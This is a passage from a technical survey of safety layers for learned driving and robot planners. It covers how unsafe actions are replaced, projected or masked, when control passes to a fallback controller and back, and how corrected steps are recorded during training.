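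Some systems use a method between replacement and projection. They test several candidates close to the rejected action and execute the nearest one that passes, or the fallback if none does. This needs only a yes-or-no test, but it can miss safe actions that a solver would find.

Masking acts before the planner chooses. If π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the planner picks action *a*, the masked planner picks it with probability

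π<sub>m</sub>(*a*|*s*) = φ(*s*, *a*) π(*a*|*s*) / Σ π(*a*′|*s*), summed over all *a*′ in *A*<sub>φ</sub>(*s*).

Suppose a network gives "change left" a probability of 0.5, "keep lane" 0.3 and "change right" 0.2. If changing left is unsafe, masking removes it and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. To do this, the checker has to find all or a large part of the safe set, and the builder needs access to the network's scores. A sealed planner that outputs only one trajectory can't be masked.

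Masking is much harder when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues proposed rescaling the planner's full range to fit the safe range:

*a*<sub>exec</sub> = (*a* − *a*<sub>min</sub>) × (safe range / full range) + lowest safe value.

If sideways acceleration ranges from −2 to 2 m/s² and the safe range is −1 to 1, a proposal of 1.5 becomes 0.75, and a proposal of 0.8, which was already safe, becomes 0.4. The method also requires both ranges to have the same centre. For the two cars in one lane, the follower's range is −4 to 2 m/s², centred on −1. If the safe range is −4 to 0, the largest part centred on −1 is −2 to 0, so the planner could no longer brake harder than 2 m/s².

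### Why projection favours the boundary

Suppose the two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, slightly more than 35 m apart, so that the checker accepts any acceleration from −4 to 0 m/s². An untrained planner proposes values spread evenly between −4 and 2 m/s², so one third of its proposals are unsafe.

| Operation | What happens to the unsafe third | Average acceleration executed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by the fallback | Becomes full braking | −2.67 m/s² |
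| Replacement by a random safe action | Spreads evenly over the safe range | −2 m/s² |
| Projection | Becomes exactly 0 m/s² | −1.33 m/s² |
| Masking | Never arises, because the planner draws only from the safe range | −2 m/s² |

Projection changes the planner's driving least, but it executes the same value a third of the time. This repetition occurs because the safe action nearest to an unsafe one always lies on the boundary of the safe set, since from any point inside the set one could move closer to the proposal. Projection therefore moves every unsafe proposal to the boundary, no matter how far outside the set it was.

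Choosing actions on the boundary of the safe set can leave few safe actions for the next cycle. If the follower holds its speed at just over 35 m behind the leader and the leader brakes as hard as it can, the only action that passes in the next cycle is full braking. If the follower had braked at 1 m/s² instead, any braking from about 2.9 to 4 m/s² would pass. Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where a few consecutive unsafe proposals quickly left a very small safe set. Small numerical errors can also make an action on the boundary unsafe or leave the solver without a solution.

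They suggest projecting to a point some margin inside the safe set. They also cite Fisac and colleagues' argument for choosing the action that takes the system as far as possible from the unsafe states, which may work better when the model is uncertain. For a car, that would often mean braking hard, which loses most of the advantage of projection.

### A safe set in two parts

A car is parked in the middle of a wide one-way street. The checker accepts a path past it only if the lateral offset *y* is at least 1.5 m on either side, so the safe set is *y* ≤ −1.5 or *y* ≥ 1.5, with a forbidden strip 3 m wide in between. Two cars of ordinary width would need more room, but the argument is the same.

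In one cycle the planner proposes an offset of +0.1 m, and the nearest safe offset is +1.5 m. In the next cycle it proposes −0.1 m, and the nearest safe offset is −1.5 m. A 0.2 m change in the proposal therefore shifts the corrected plan by 3 m.

This can't happen if the safe set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Projection onto a fixed convex set never moves two proposals further apart. If the set is in two parts, projection can move them further apart, and at *y* = 0 the nearest safe offset isn't unique.

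If the planner's proposals keep switching between the left and right sides of a parked car, the vehicle steers a little left, then a little right, and drives almost straight at it. At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s², and at least 8.7 m to move 1.5 m sideways with the same acceleration. A layer with a verified fallback will still stop the vehicle in time, but behind a car it could have passed. A layer that only shifts the path sideways may not have enough distance left to avoid the parked car.

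With masking, the planner can also switch between "pass left" and "pass right" in every cycle if the network scores them almost equally, because a tiny change in the scene can then reverse their order.

### Letting a solver choose the side

Kochdumper and colleagues developed a projection method that can handle safe sets with several parts. It starts by computing one reachable set for all the commands that the car could give, instead of checking a single proposal. The set takes the form of a polynomial zonotope, in which every reachable state is written as

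*x* = *p*(α) + (disturbances and approximation errors).

The numbers α, each between −1 and 1, describe the command, and *p* is a polynomial. Because the formula preserves how the state depends on the command, the software can compute which commands lead into an obstacle.

An obstacle is a polygon or its equivalent in more dimensions, and a point is outside it if it lies beyond at least one of its sides. For side *l*, with outward direction *n<sub>l</sub>* and position *b<sub>l</sub>*, the condition is

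*n<sub>l</sub>* · *p*(α) − *e<sub>l</sub>* > *b<sub>l</sub>*,

where *e<sub>l</sub>* is the furthest that disturbances and errors could push the car towards the obstacle. The solver then finds the α closest to the proposal that satisfies this condition for at least one side of every obstacle, at every time step. A yes-or-no variable for each side records which condition applies. With the parked car, one variable stands for passing on the left and another for passing on the right.

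The test vehicle was a model racing car 51 cm long, with a top speed of 0.5 m/s. On its own, a planner trained in simulation drove the car into an obstacle. With the safety layer, the car went round the obstacle and reached its goal. The solver took 0.14 s on average on the car's own processor. In that time, the model car travels 7 cm at top speed, and a full-sized car at 20 m/s would travel 2.8 m.

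The second driving test used 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with set-based predictions of the other vehicles.

| | Collisions | Goal reached | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 10 | 1,907 | – |
| With projection | 0 | 1,925 | 0.043 s |
| With similar constraints merged | 0 | 1,924 | 0.035 s |

The layer increased the number of completed trips by 18, whereas the layers in many other studies reduce it. At most ten of the extra successes can be scenarios that ended in a collision without the layer, so the corrections must have helped in other scenarios too. In the scenario that Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate, the uncorrected car changed lanes too early and hit a lorry, while the corrected car changed lanes a little later and reached its goal.

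The guarantee in this test covered only the next 0.8 s, and a car at 20 m/s with assured braking of 4 m/s² needs 5 s to stop. The absence of collisions over a whole trip is therefore an empirical result. Kochdumper and colleagues say that a guarantee without a time limit would need either a fail-safe planner or a requirement that every plan end in a safe stop.

In a simulation of a drone flying through a tunnel full of obstacles, the solver's average correction was 1.13 m/s, against 1.22 m/s for an earlier method that samples candidate actions. Both methods intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps. The improvement is modest, given that the worst-case solving time can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables.

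### Holding on to a side

The solver treats both sides of the parked car correctly, but it solves each cycle independently, so its solution would still jump from one side to the other. The simplest remedy is to fix the corresponding variable once the layer has sent the car left, and keep it fixed until the car has passed the parked one. The safe set is then *y* ≥ 1.5 m, and proposals of +0.1 and −0.1 m both become +1.5 m. Fixing the variables also makes the problem easier to solve.

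With several obstacles, the layer can choose a driving corridor, a connected stretch of free space that extends over time as well as along the road. One corridor might pass left of a parked car and then behind a cyclist. Five obstacles with two ways round each allow up to 32 combinations, so it helps to choose one and project only within it. Kochdumper and colleagues similarly suggest replacing a non-convex safe region with its largest convex part to save computing time. This also prevents the jump as long as the largest part stays on the same side.

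A safety layer that commits to passing on one side must be able to abandon that choice. If an oncoming vehicle blocks the left side, the layer has to brake, or move to the right if a plan on that side still passes the check. To keep small drifts from triggering a switch, a builder could require the proposal to lie well past the middle, say by half a metre, before the layer considers the other side.

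### Masking lane changes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) applies a mask to a planner that chooses between manoeuvres on a motorway. The planner can change lanes to the left or right, or stay in its lane. A fourth action, a verified cruise controller, serves as the fallback.

For each manoeuvre, the layer generates trajectories with different durations, final speeds and lateral positions, and discards those that the car can't drive. It picks the best of the rest and adds full braking at the end. If the result overlaps any space that other vehicles could occupy, the mask removes the manoeuvre. Once a lane change has begun, the planner can only continue it until the car is nearly parallel to the new lane and within a quarter of a lane's width of its centre. This prevents the car from switching back and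 forth between lanes.

Krasowski and colleagues tested two kinds of network on recorded German motorway traffic. They removed one vehicle from each recording of about 12 s and gave the planner the task of reaching that vehicle's final position.

| | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Network with memory, no mask | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Network with memory, mask | 0% | 87.5% |
| Network without memory, no mask | 0.8% | 97.1% |
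| Network without memory, mask | 0% | 75.4% |

The figures exclude collisions that the automated car did not cause, because recorded vehicles can't react to it. When Krasowski and colleagues added the mask to networks trained without it, those networks also reached the goal in 87% of cases. For the network with memory, most of the drop in goal-reaching therefore comes from the mask's restrictions during driving, not from what the network learned in training.

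More cautious assumptions would tighten the restrictions. The study's safe-distance formula assumes that every car can brake at 11.5 m/s² and that the follower reacts in 0.32 s, so two cars travelling at 20 m/s need a gap of only 6.4 m.

The mask also needed a lot of computation, because the layer had to check every manoeuvre, not just the one the planner chose. An average training step took 5.46 s with the mask and 0.112 s without it. Krasowski and colleagues say the software would need optimising before use in real vehicles.

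City junctions are harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff) uses a longer list of 63 actions, which combine three lane choices, three directions at the next junction and seven accelerations. On recorded traffic from three places in Aachen, the masked planner caused no collisions but reached its goal in only 25% to 30% of test scenarios. Without the mask, the planner reached its goal in 44% to 75% of scenarios and collided in 1.4% to 7.2%.

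The junction check was mainly responsible, because it kept the car out of any junction that another vehicle might enter, regardless of right of way. With only the lane check switched on, the planner reached its goal in 55% to 76% of scenarios but still collided in 1.9% to 4.6%. The recordings also left out pedestrians and cyclists, who would have restricted the car further. Unlike the motorway system, this one abandons a lane change that becomes unsafe and executes the fail-safe plan.

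Masks that respond to the traffic in this way are still uncommon. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that most work on masking uses simulators unrelated to driving, or fixed rules that ignore the vehicle's current state. It also describes a system that masks lane changes but not the continuous speed command. The speed command in such a system would need its own replacement or projection step.

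### Keeping the path and changing the speed

A correction can also slow the car down without changing the planned path, so it never makes the path jump. PC-Diffuser does this for a driving planner, but the fullest account comes from robotics. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) develops a path-consistent filter for diffusion policies, which are networks that learn from demonstrations and generate a short sequence of actions at a time.

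The stated reason for keeping the path is that such networks learn from demonstrations. A filter that pushes a robot sideways, away from a person, takes it to positions that never occurred in the demonstrations, where the network performs badly and may not steer the robot back. A robot that waits on its intended path stays in a position similar to those in the demonstrations.

The filter works as follows:

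1. It turns the network's sequence of actions into a list of waypoints and computes the fastest smooth trajectory through them that respects the robot's limits.
2. At each safety step, up to 1,000 times a second, it takes the next piece of this trajectory and adds a stop along the same path.
3. It verifies the combined motion with reachable sets, as online verification does for a car, and the robot follows the last verified stop if the check fails.

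This is replacement, with a fallback that follows the planner's own path. Römer and colleagues gave the network camera images and joint angles but not the robot's speed, because slowing the robot would otherwise have produced inputs unlike the training data. Driving planners usually do receive the car's speed, so they could perform poorly when the car is crawling or standing still halfway through a manoeuvre.

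All the tests used robot arms. The three real tasks took place close to a person or a model of one, and two different networks each attempted one of them. On average, the arm completed 79% of runs without the filter and 80% with it. It broke the safety limits in every run without the filter and in none with it.

In one of these tasks, sorting blocks while a person took some of them away, Römer and colleagues also tried a barrier function that moved the arm out of the way. Its success rate was 43%, compared with 80% for the path-consistent filter. In simulation, the barrier function succeeded 4% of the time and the filter 69%, but a rate as low as 4% may mean that the barrier function suited those tasks badly, so the sorting task is the fairer comparison.

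A car can't use this method unchanged. An arm can stop almost instantly, but the follower in the two-car example needs 50 m, and stopping in a live lane is itself hazardous. The filter would also leave the car waiting behind the parked car, because slowing down only helps if the obstacle is going to move. Römer and colleagues designed the filter for moving objects and left stationary ones to future work. A driving layer could slow down on the planned path first, and choose a side to pass on only if the obstacle hasn't moved.

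### Choosing between them

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three operations on a simulated pendulum and drone, and they advise against projection unless the builder already has a barrier function or a predictive filter. Replacement was easier to build and worked better than projection. However, neither task involved traffic. They also cite a driving comparison by Wang in which the vehicle reached its goal more often with projection than with masking. With masking, it had only three actions to choose from, which may explain the result.

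The choice between replacement, projection and masking usually depends mostly on what the planner outputs and what the checker can do. The computing times below come from different machines and tasks, so they are only a rough guide. With any of the three methods, the layer also needs a stored fallback for cycles in which the correction fails or arrives late.

| Planner's output | What the checker can provide | Computing time | Suitable correction |
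|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of manoeuvres | A yes or no for every manoeuvre | Grows with the length of the list | Masking, with a lane change held until it is finished or unsafe |
| Ranked list of manoeuvres | A yes or no, with time for only a few checks | One check per attempt | Replacement by the next manoeuvre that passes |
| Command or trajectory | A yes or no for one plan | No more than the check itself | Replacement by the stored fallback |
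| Continuous command | One convex region with linear limits | Up to about 5 ms | Projection, with a margin inside the boundary |
| Continuous command | Several separate regions | About 40 to 140 ms if a solver compares them all | Projection within one region, held from cycle to cycle |
| Trajectory blocked by something that will move | A test of the path with a stop along it | About 0.2 ms on a robot arm | Same path at a lower speed |

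## Handing control to the fallback and back again

When the layer rejects a plan, it hands the car to a fallback controller and must later decide when the learned planner may resume. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback in the classic Simplex architecture kept control permanently after a switch, and that little work existed on switching back. A permanent switch would suit a car poorly, because a single rejected plan would disable the learned planner for the rest of the trip.

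Switching in either direction can cause problems even when both controllers are good. The layer may alternate rapidly between them, which is called chattering. The steering or acceleration may jump at each switch. The planner may also resume in a state unlike anything in its training data.

### Chattering at the threshold

Take the two cars in one lane again, with the leader at a steady 20 m/s. The learned planner drives the follower at 21 m/s, which closes the gap at 1 m/s, and the fallback drives it at 19 m/s, which opens the gap at 1 m/s. The layer checks the gap ten times a second and uses the fallback whenever the gap is below 41 m. (At 21 m/s, with a half-second response and 4 m/s² of braking, the follower needs 40.6 m.)

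If the gap is 41.05 m and the planner is driving, the gap is 40.95 m at the next check and the fallback takes over. At the check after that, the gap is 41.05 m again and the planner resumes control. The controllers can alternate like this in nearly every cycle as long as the leader holds its speed. A real car can't change its speed by 2 m/s in a tenth of a second, so its throttle and brake commands alternate while its speed stays near 20 m/s.

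The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses two thresholds instead of one. The fallback takes over below 41 m and keeps control until the gap reaches 43 m. It needs 2 s to open the gap by 2 m, and the planner needs 2 s to close it again, so switches fall from about ten a second to one every two seconds. The cycle continues, because the planner's target gap is still shorter than the layer allows.

The extra 2 m must lie entirely on the safe side of the original threshold. If the band ran from 40 to 42 m, centred on 41 m, the planner could let the gap shrink to 40 m. If the leader then braked as hard as it could, the follower would need 0.6 m more than it had and would hit the leader at about 2 m/s. The band must also be wider than the noise in the measured gap, or the noise alone will trigger switches.

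Barrier-function filters can also chatter, even though they have no fallback phase. Small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn the safety constraint on and off, which makes the commands rough and wears out the actuators (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*).

### How long to stay with one controller

Switching between two controllers can drive a car further from the middle of its lane, even if each controller would bring it back on its own. Engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a controller is stable. This function is a measure of the car's error that the controller keeps reducing. Each controller has its own measure, and one might give most weight to the sideways offset and the other to the heading. The car's position and heading stay the same at the moment of switching, but an error that is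 small on one measure can be large on the other.

The average dwell-time condition limits how often the layer may switch. It uses three quantities:

- λ is the rate at which the active controller reduces its own measure, so that the measure shrinks at least as fast as e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>.
- μ is the largest factor by which one measure can exceed the other in the same state.
- τ is the average time between switches.

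After *N* switches in *t* seconds, the error measure is at most μ<sup>*N*</sup>e<sup>−λ*t*</sup> times its starting value. Over a long drive *N* is about *t*/τ, so this bound shrinks towards zero only if

τ > ln μ / λ.

For μ = 4 and λ = 0.8 per second, the average time between switches has to exceed 1.386/0.8 = 1.73 s. If the layer switches every second, each phase multiplies the bound by 4e<sup>−0.8</sup>, or about 1.8, and after ten phases the bound is more than 300 times as large. If the layer switches every two seconds, the factor is 0.81 and the error decays toward zero. A few quick switches raise the bound only temporarily if longer phases make up for them.

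This condition assumes that both controllers are stable, with a known λ for each. Nobody can supply λ for an unverified neural network, so 1.73 s is only a guide for a learned planner. A builder can get a firmer result from the fallback's measure alone. If the fallback takes over when its measure reaches a set limit, and then shrinks the measure exponentially at a rate of 0.8 per second, the measure will fall to a quarter of the limit within 1.73 s, however badly the planner drove before.

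A minimum dwell time must delay only the return to the planner, not the switch to the fallback. Suppose the planner has just resumed control of a car travelling at 20 m/s, slightly more than 35 m behind the leader, when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The gap is large enough to avoid a collision if the car starts braking within half a second. If the dwell time keeps the planner in control for the full 1.73 s and the planner holds the car's speed, the car hits the stationary leader at 14 m/s (50 km/h).

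Because the layer can cut a planner phase short at any moment, the fallback phases must be long enough to raise the average. With the numbers above, each fallback phase would have to last more than 3.47 s, twice the required average, to satisfy the condition even when the planner phases are very short.

### Jumps in steering and acceleration

Suppose a following car is travelling at 20 m/s and accelerating at 1 m/s² when the fallback takes over and brakes at 4 m/s². The commanded acceleration changes by 5 m/s² in one control cycle. Spreading the change evenly over half a second would be more comfortable, but it would increase the stopping distance from 50 m to 56.2 m. A builder who smooths the switch this way has to add the extra 6.2 m to the safe distance, or the proof no longer covers the car's actual braking.

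Returning control to the planner is less urgent than handing it to the fallback, so the layer can usually make that change more gradually. The checker should then test the smoothed command, because the car will execute that command and not the planner's original proposal.

In *CoSafe* (2026), a roadside unit sends safe trajectories to automated vehicles whose own plans are unsafe. Each vehicle follows its own plan until it receives a safe trajectory, then tracks that trajectory with a controller that penalises large commands and rapid changes in them. This should smooth the switch, but it may also make the vehicle lag behind the safe trajectory, and the safety margin has to cover any lag.

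A stored fail-safe trajectory begins at a point on the planned trajectory, so the position, heading and speed already match when it takes over. A separate fallback controller that corrects its steering by adding up past errors can build up a large correction while the planner is driving, then apply all of it at once when it takes over. Engineers can avoid this by resetting the controller at the switch so that its first command matches the last one executed.

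Another option is to blend the two controllers. The layer executes (1 − σ) times the planner's command plus σ times the fallback's, and σ rises from 0 to 1 as the car approaches the safety boundary. Jäger and colleagues (2026) warn that this blend is hard to prove safe, because the two commands can cancel each other. For example, if the planner steers left around a parked car and the fallback steers right, an equal blend steers the car straight at it. The proof may also require the fallback to start contributing earlier than necessary.

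### When the planner may take over again

*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, has an explicit rule for each direction. The layer runs a check every Δ seconds:

1. If the planner is driving, and any state that the robot could reach within 2Δ is outside the safe set, the fallback takes over.
2. If the fallback is driving, and the robot is inside a smaller set of "safer" states, the planner takes over.
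3. Otherwise, nothing changes.

Looking two periods ahead gives the layer time to act. If the check passes, the robot is safe until the next check and for one period after it, whatever the planner does. The smaller set, which provides the hysteresis, should contain only states that pass the 2Δ test with some margin, or the fallback will take over again at the next check. The larger set, which *SOTER* calls "safe", must be invariant under the fallback.

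*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies two-way switching to lane changes. Its system, Simplex-Drive, combines a planner trained by reinforcement learning with a fallback based on velocity obstacles. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision with another road user, usually on the assumption that the other keeps its present velocity. The fallback chooses a velocity outside all such sets. A verified mode manager monitors the car and switches between the planner and the fallback according to safety conditions.

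Chen and colleagues prove Simplex-Drive correct and report that it always kept the car safe in simulated lane changes in dense traffic, without reducing performance. *Runtime assurance of learning based lane changing control* describes a closely related system and proves that its switching logic avoids collisions. In simulated motorway traffic of varying density, that system kept what the paper calls a considerable level of efficiency. Both results show that two-way switching can work when the layer knows where the other cars are. Later work on end-to-end planners criticises Simplex-Drive for being tested without real sensor data.

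### A fixed wait of twelve seconds

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* how a long minimum dwell time affects performance. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of a path along a pavement. A reinforcement-learning controller drove at up to 1 m/s, and the fallback, which steers towards a point 1 m ahead on the path, drove at up to 0.5 m/s.

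Simulations of the fallback from 11,907 starting states, on 100 random paths each, identified the recoverable region, the set of states from which it always returned to the path. The slowest of these recoveries took 12.45 s, which became the dwell time. The learned controller could resume only after this time had passed and only if the robot was inside the recoverable region. The fallback could take over without waiting.

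They tested a fully trained controller and another whose training they had stopped early to make it unsafe. These are the results on a 70 m track with square corners:

| | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Trained controller alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Trained controller with layer | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained controller alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
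| Undertrained controller with layer | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

The layer kept both controllers within the 1 m limit, but the robot moved hardly any faster than with the fallback alone. Much of this is due to the 12.45 s dwell time, in which the robot travels about 6 m at 0.5 m/s, while the straight sections between corners were only 7.5 m or 10 m long. On a gently curving track, the trained controller lost almost no speed, and Jäger and colleagues conclude that the fallback wasn't needed there.

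The largest distance with the layer was 0.936 m, well above the worst case of 0.681 m in the simulations. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp corners that the simulated paths hadn't covered. The region therefore rests on an empirical claim, even though the robot stayed within its limit.

### Several fallbacks and a return based on the state

The 2026 system replaces the fixed wait with a test of the robot's state. The planner resumes when the fallback's error measure falls below α times a certified limit, where the hysteresis ratio α is at most 1. The robot therefore doesn't have to wait for the longest recovery time seen in simulation. In one run, a jump in the replanned path triggered a false alarm, and the fallback drove for a single control period of 0.05 s. Under the 2025 rule, the same alarm would have kept the fallback in control for more than 12 s.

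The system also has two fallbacks. One has a target speed of 1 m/s and can recover from a wider range of states than the other, which has a target speed of 1.5 m/s. Before the robot drives, software computes the states from which each fallback provably recovers, separately for different path curvatures. At run time, the layer predicts where the planner's command would take the robot and accepts the command if either fallback could recover from there. During a recovery, the layer may switch fallbacks only if the new one has a shorter worst-case recovery time. This limits the number of switches, so the layer can't keep alternating between the fallbacks.

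In simulations that matched the mathematical model, Jäger and colleagues reversed the planner's steering for three seconds. With both fallbacks available, the layer let the planner drift 0.44 m from the path on average before intervening, compared with 0.41 m with only the slower fallback and 0.39 m with only the faster one. Recovery took about 2.5 s on average, and the robot stayed within 1 m of the path in all 4,000 runs.

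On the real robot, the result depended on how far ahead the layer predicted. The table gives the largest distance from the path over three circular tracks.

| Prediction | Slower fallback | Faster fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

Predicting one control period ahead is enough in theory, but the real robot ended up more than 9 m off its path because the model leaves out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. With a 0.5 s prediction, each fallback worked alone, but using both together broke the 1 m limit three times. Jäger and colleagues trace these violations to direct switches to the faster fallback during a recovery. Every additional switch therefore needs its own margin, even between two verified controllers. Jäger and colleagues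 chose the prediction time by trial, and they propose adding the missing effects to the model so that the time can be certified.

They also argue that no dwell time is necessary, because switching near the path is stable in any order when all the controllers reduce the same error measure. That argument covers the fallbacks but not the planner, since nobody has shown that the neural network reduces the measure. After control returns to the planner, the check on every new command protects the robot. Changing α from 0.8 to 1.0 in simulation had no consistent effect, probably because the region for returning control to the planner already lay well inside the region for leaving it there.

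The final test ran a neural network, trained to imitate a human operator, on a realistic urban route. In three runs, the fallbacks took over once per run on average (not counting the start and the end), for at most 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. The layer took 0.028 ms per decision on average and 4.13 ms at worst, well within the 50 ms control period. The method looks practical for a robot that only follows a path, but adding the positions and speeds of other vehicles would make the advance computation far larger.

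### Resuming in an unfamiliar state

Emergency braking can leave the car crawling along a motorway or standing at an angle across a lane, and recordings of normal driving contain few such states. If the planner uses the last few seconds of motion as input, that input also now contains a manoeuvre the planner didn't generate. The planner may therefore still produce poor plans even when the car is in a safe state.

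Warm-starting the planner reduces this risk. The planner keeps running while the fallback drives, and its inputs show what the car is actually doing, so its internal memory is up to date when it resumes control. The layer can also check the plans it isn't executing. *Causal Scene Narration* does something similar for a model that turns camera images and written instructions into waypoints. Its two-way monitor tests at every step whether the heading of the predicted waypoints suits the instruction, the car's speed and the presence of a junction.

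*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues) bases its return condition on the same idea. It supervises end-to-end planners, which are networks that turn camera images into a trajectory. It predicts the movement of the car and the surrounding traffic over the next three seconds and flags three hazards: a collision, a missed stop signal, and the car stalling in the road. The fallback takes over when at least four of the last five checks show a collision or a missed signal, or when the car has been stalled for a set time. The planner keeps proposing trajectories and takes back control after 20 checks in a row without a hazard. Any hazard restarts the count.

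Wang and colleagues varied these numbers with one planner, UniAD, on ten routes. In the table, a takeover counts as needed if a violation followed within three seconds, and a violation counts as caught if a takeover preceded it.

| Hazards needed for takeover | Clear checks needed for return | Takeovers that were needed | Violations caught | Routes completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
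| 1 of 1 | 20 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 4 of 5 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| 4 of 5 | 20 | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 40 | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 of 5 | 20 | 57% | 67% | 20% |
| 8 of 10 | 20 | 60% | 50% | 20% |

With only ten routes, a difference of ten percentage points is one route, so the best waiting time before returning control to the learned planner is uncertain. The drop in violations caught is more informative. Waiting for stronger evidence of a hazard delays the switch to the fallback, so some takeovers come too late or never happen. The chosen setting, four of five, also delays that switch, by at least 0.2 s in the simulator. UniAD takes about 0.53 s to produce each trajectory on the test computers, so four checks would take about 2.1 s in real time, while a car at 20 m/s travels 43 m. Switching at the first flag and returning sooner after a false alarm would filter out errors with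 less risk.

The overall results are still substantial. On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, with positions estimated from camera images, they were:

| Planner | Routes completed without a violation | Collisions per km | Stalls per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% → 32.7% | 8.23 → 4.31 | 3.51 → 0.64 |
| UniAD | 14.1% → 39.6% | 10.66 → 4.90 | 2.30 → 0.61 |
| VAD | 17.3% → 39.1% | 10.67 → 5.16 | 3.11 → 0.92 |

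The paper's headline figure, a 150% average improvement in driving score, is less informative because it averages a 54% gain on these routes with a 247% gain on 20 long routes. On the long routes, scores rose from below 1 to about 2 out of 100, and no planner completed a route without a violation.

Wang and colleagues also offer a formal guarantee, provided that perception and the motion model are accurate. But when they gave ARGUS exact positions from the simulator, the three planners still had about four collisions per kilometre. Other road users may have caused some of these, but the guarantee also has weaknesses. It assumes that the layer switches as soon as a takeover is necessary, whereas the rule requires four flags first. It also relies on a car-following formula set up for braking at 20 m/s², more than twice what the leader in the two-car example can achieve. At its desired speed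 of 20 m/s, 50 m behind a stationary car, this fallback would brake at only about 2 m/s², while a follower with 4 m/s² of assured braking would already need all of it to stop in time.

### Learning when to switch

Engineers usually set the thresholds by hand, but a network can also learn them. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a switching rule in a detailed flight simulator, where it consistently outperformed a hand-designed rule. The study covered only recovery controllers that end the mission and left the return of control to future work.

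A learned rule could work well for deciding when to return control to the planner, because whether the planner will cope depends on many details that a simple threshold ignores. But the safety proof depends on the switch, and a learned rule has the same weakness as any learned critic. A builder can keep the guarantee by letting the learned rule only add caution. The rule may switch to the fallback earlier than the verified check requires, or delay the return to the planner, but it may never overrule the check when it rejects a plan. A mistake by the learned rule then reduces performance without letting an unverified plan through.

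### When the fallback ends in a stop

A stationary car satisfies the proof, but other drivers still have to avoid it. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 105 m to stop. That driver may not see the car in time at night or if it has stopped just past a bend.

Returning to traffic speed after a stop is also hard. A car that accelerates from a standstill at 2 m/s² takes 10 s to reach 20 m/s and covers 100 m. A vehicle approaching from behind at a steady 20 m/s covers 200 m in that time, so to avoid braking it must start at least 100 m back, plus a normal following distance. If the planner resumes while the car is still doing 10 m/s, the 100 m falls to 25 m, plus the same following distance. A long dwell time can therefore create a new hazard, so the layer should return control during braking if the planner's new proposals pass the check and the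 car is clear of the switching threshold.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) adds a layer between the planner and emergency braking, so that a failure doesn't have to leave the car stopped in a live lane. One fallback supervises the planner and can bring the car to a chosen stopping place on the shoulder. A second fallback, below the first, only avoids collisions. Control returns to the planner one layer at a time.

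In a simulated example, the automated car was travelling at 14 m/s among three slower cars, with its stopping place 180 m ahead. One of the other cars braked while the automated car was accelerating to merge. This broke an assumption behind the pull-over manoeuvre, so the collision-avoiding fallback took over and braked. The pull-over fallback regained control at 3.5 s, when the other car had finished braking. After such an interruption, the pull-over fallback can brake and merge behind a neighbouring car instead of resuming its old manoeuvre.

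When the planner should regain control also depends on why the fallback took over. If a pedestrian stepped into the road, the planner can resume once the road is clear and its plans pass the check. If the planner stopped responding, or its plans failed repeatedly within a few minutes, a clear road is no evidence that the fault is gone. The layer should then keep control and bring the car to the shoulder.

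## Training the planner with the safety layer in place

Engineers can add a safety layer to a finished planner, or they can run the layer during training as well. During training, the layer corrects the planner's unsafe proposals. Crashes become rare or impossible, but the planner never encounters the consequences of those proposals. What it learns from a corrected step depends on how the training software records that step.

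### Recording a corrected step

Reinforcement-learning software stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the next state and the reward. When the layer changes the action, there are two actions to choose from. Take the two cars at 20 m/s, 38 m apart, where the barrier filter caps the follower's acceleration at 0.56 m/s². The planner proposes 2.0 m/s², the car accelerates at 0.56 m/s², and the result earns a reward *r*. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this:

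| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 2.0 m/s² | *r* |
| Proposed action with penalty | 2.0 m/s² | *r* minus a penalty |
| Executed action | 0.56 m/s² | *r* |
| Both | 2.0 and 0.56 m/s², as two records | *r* minus a penalty, and *r* |

The next state is always the one that the car really reached.

Storing the executed action records the physics correctly, but the planner did not choose that action. This is a problem for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which raise or lower the probability of recent actions on the assumption that the current planner chose them. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC, TD3 and DQN can learn from actions the planner did not choose. Storing the proposed action works for both kinds, because with the layer in place, proposing 2.0 m/s² leads to the recorded next state and reward.

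With masking on a list of manoeuvres, the car always executes what the planner chose, so the proposed and executed actions are the same.

### A pendulum and a drone

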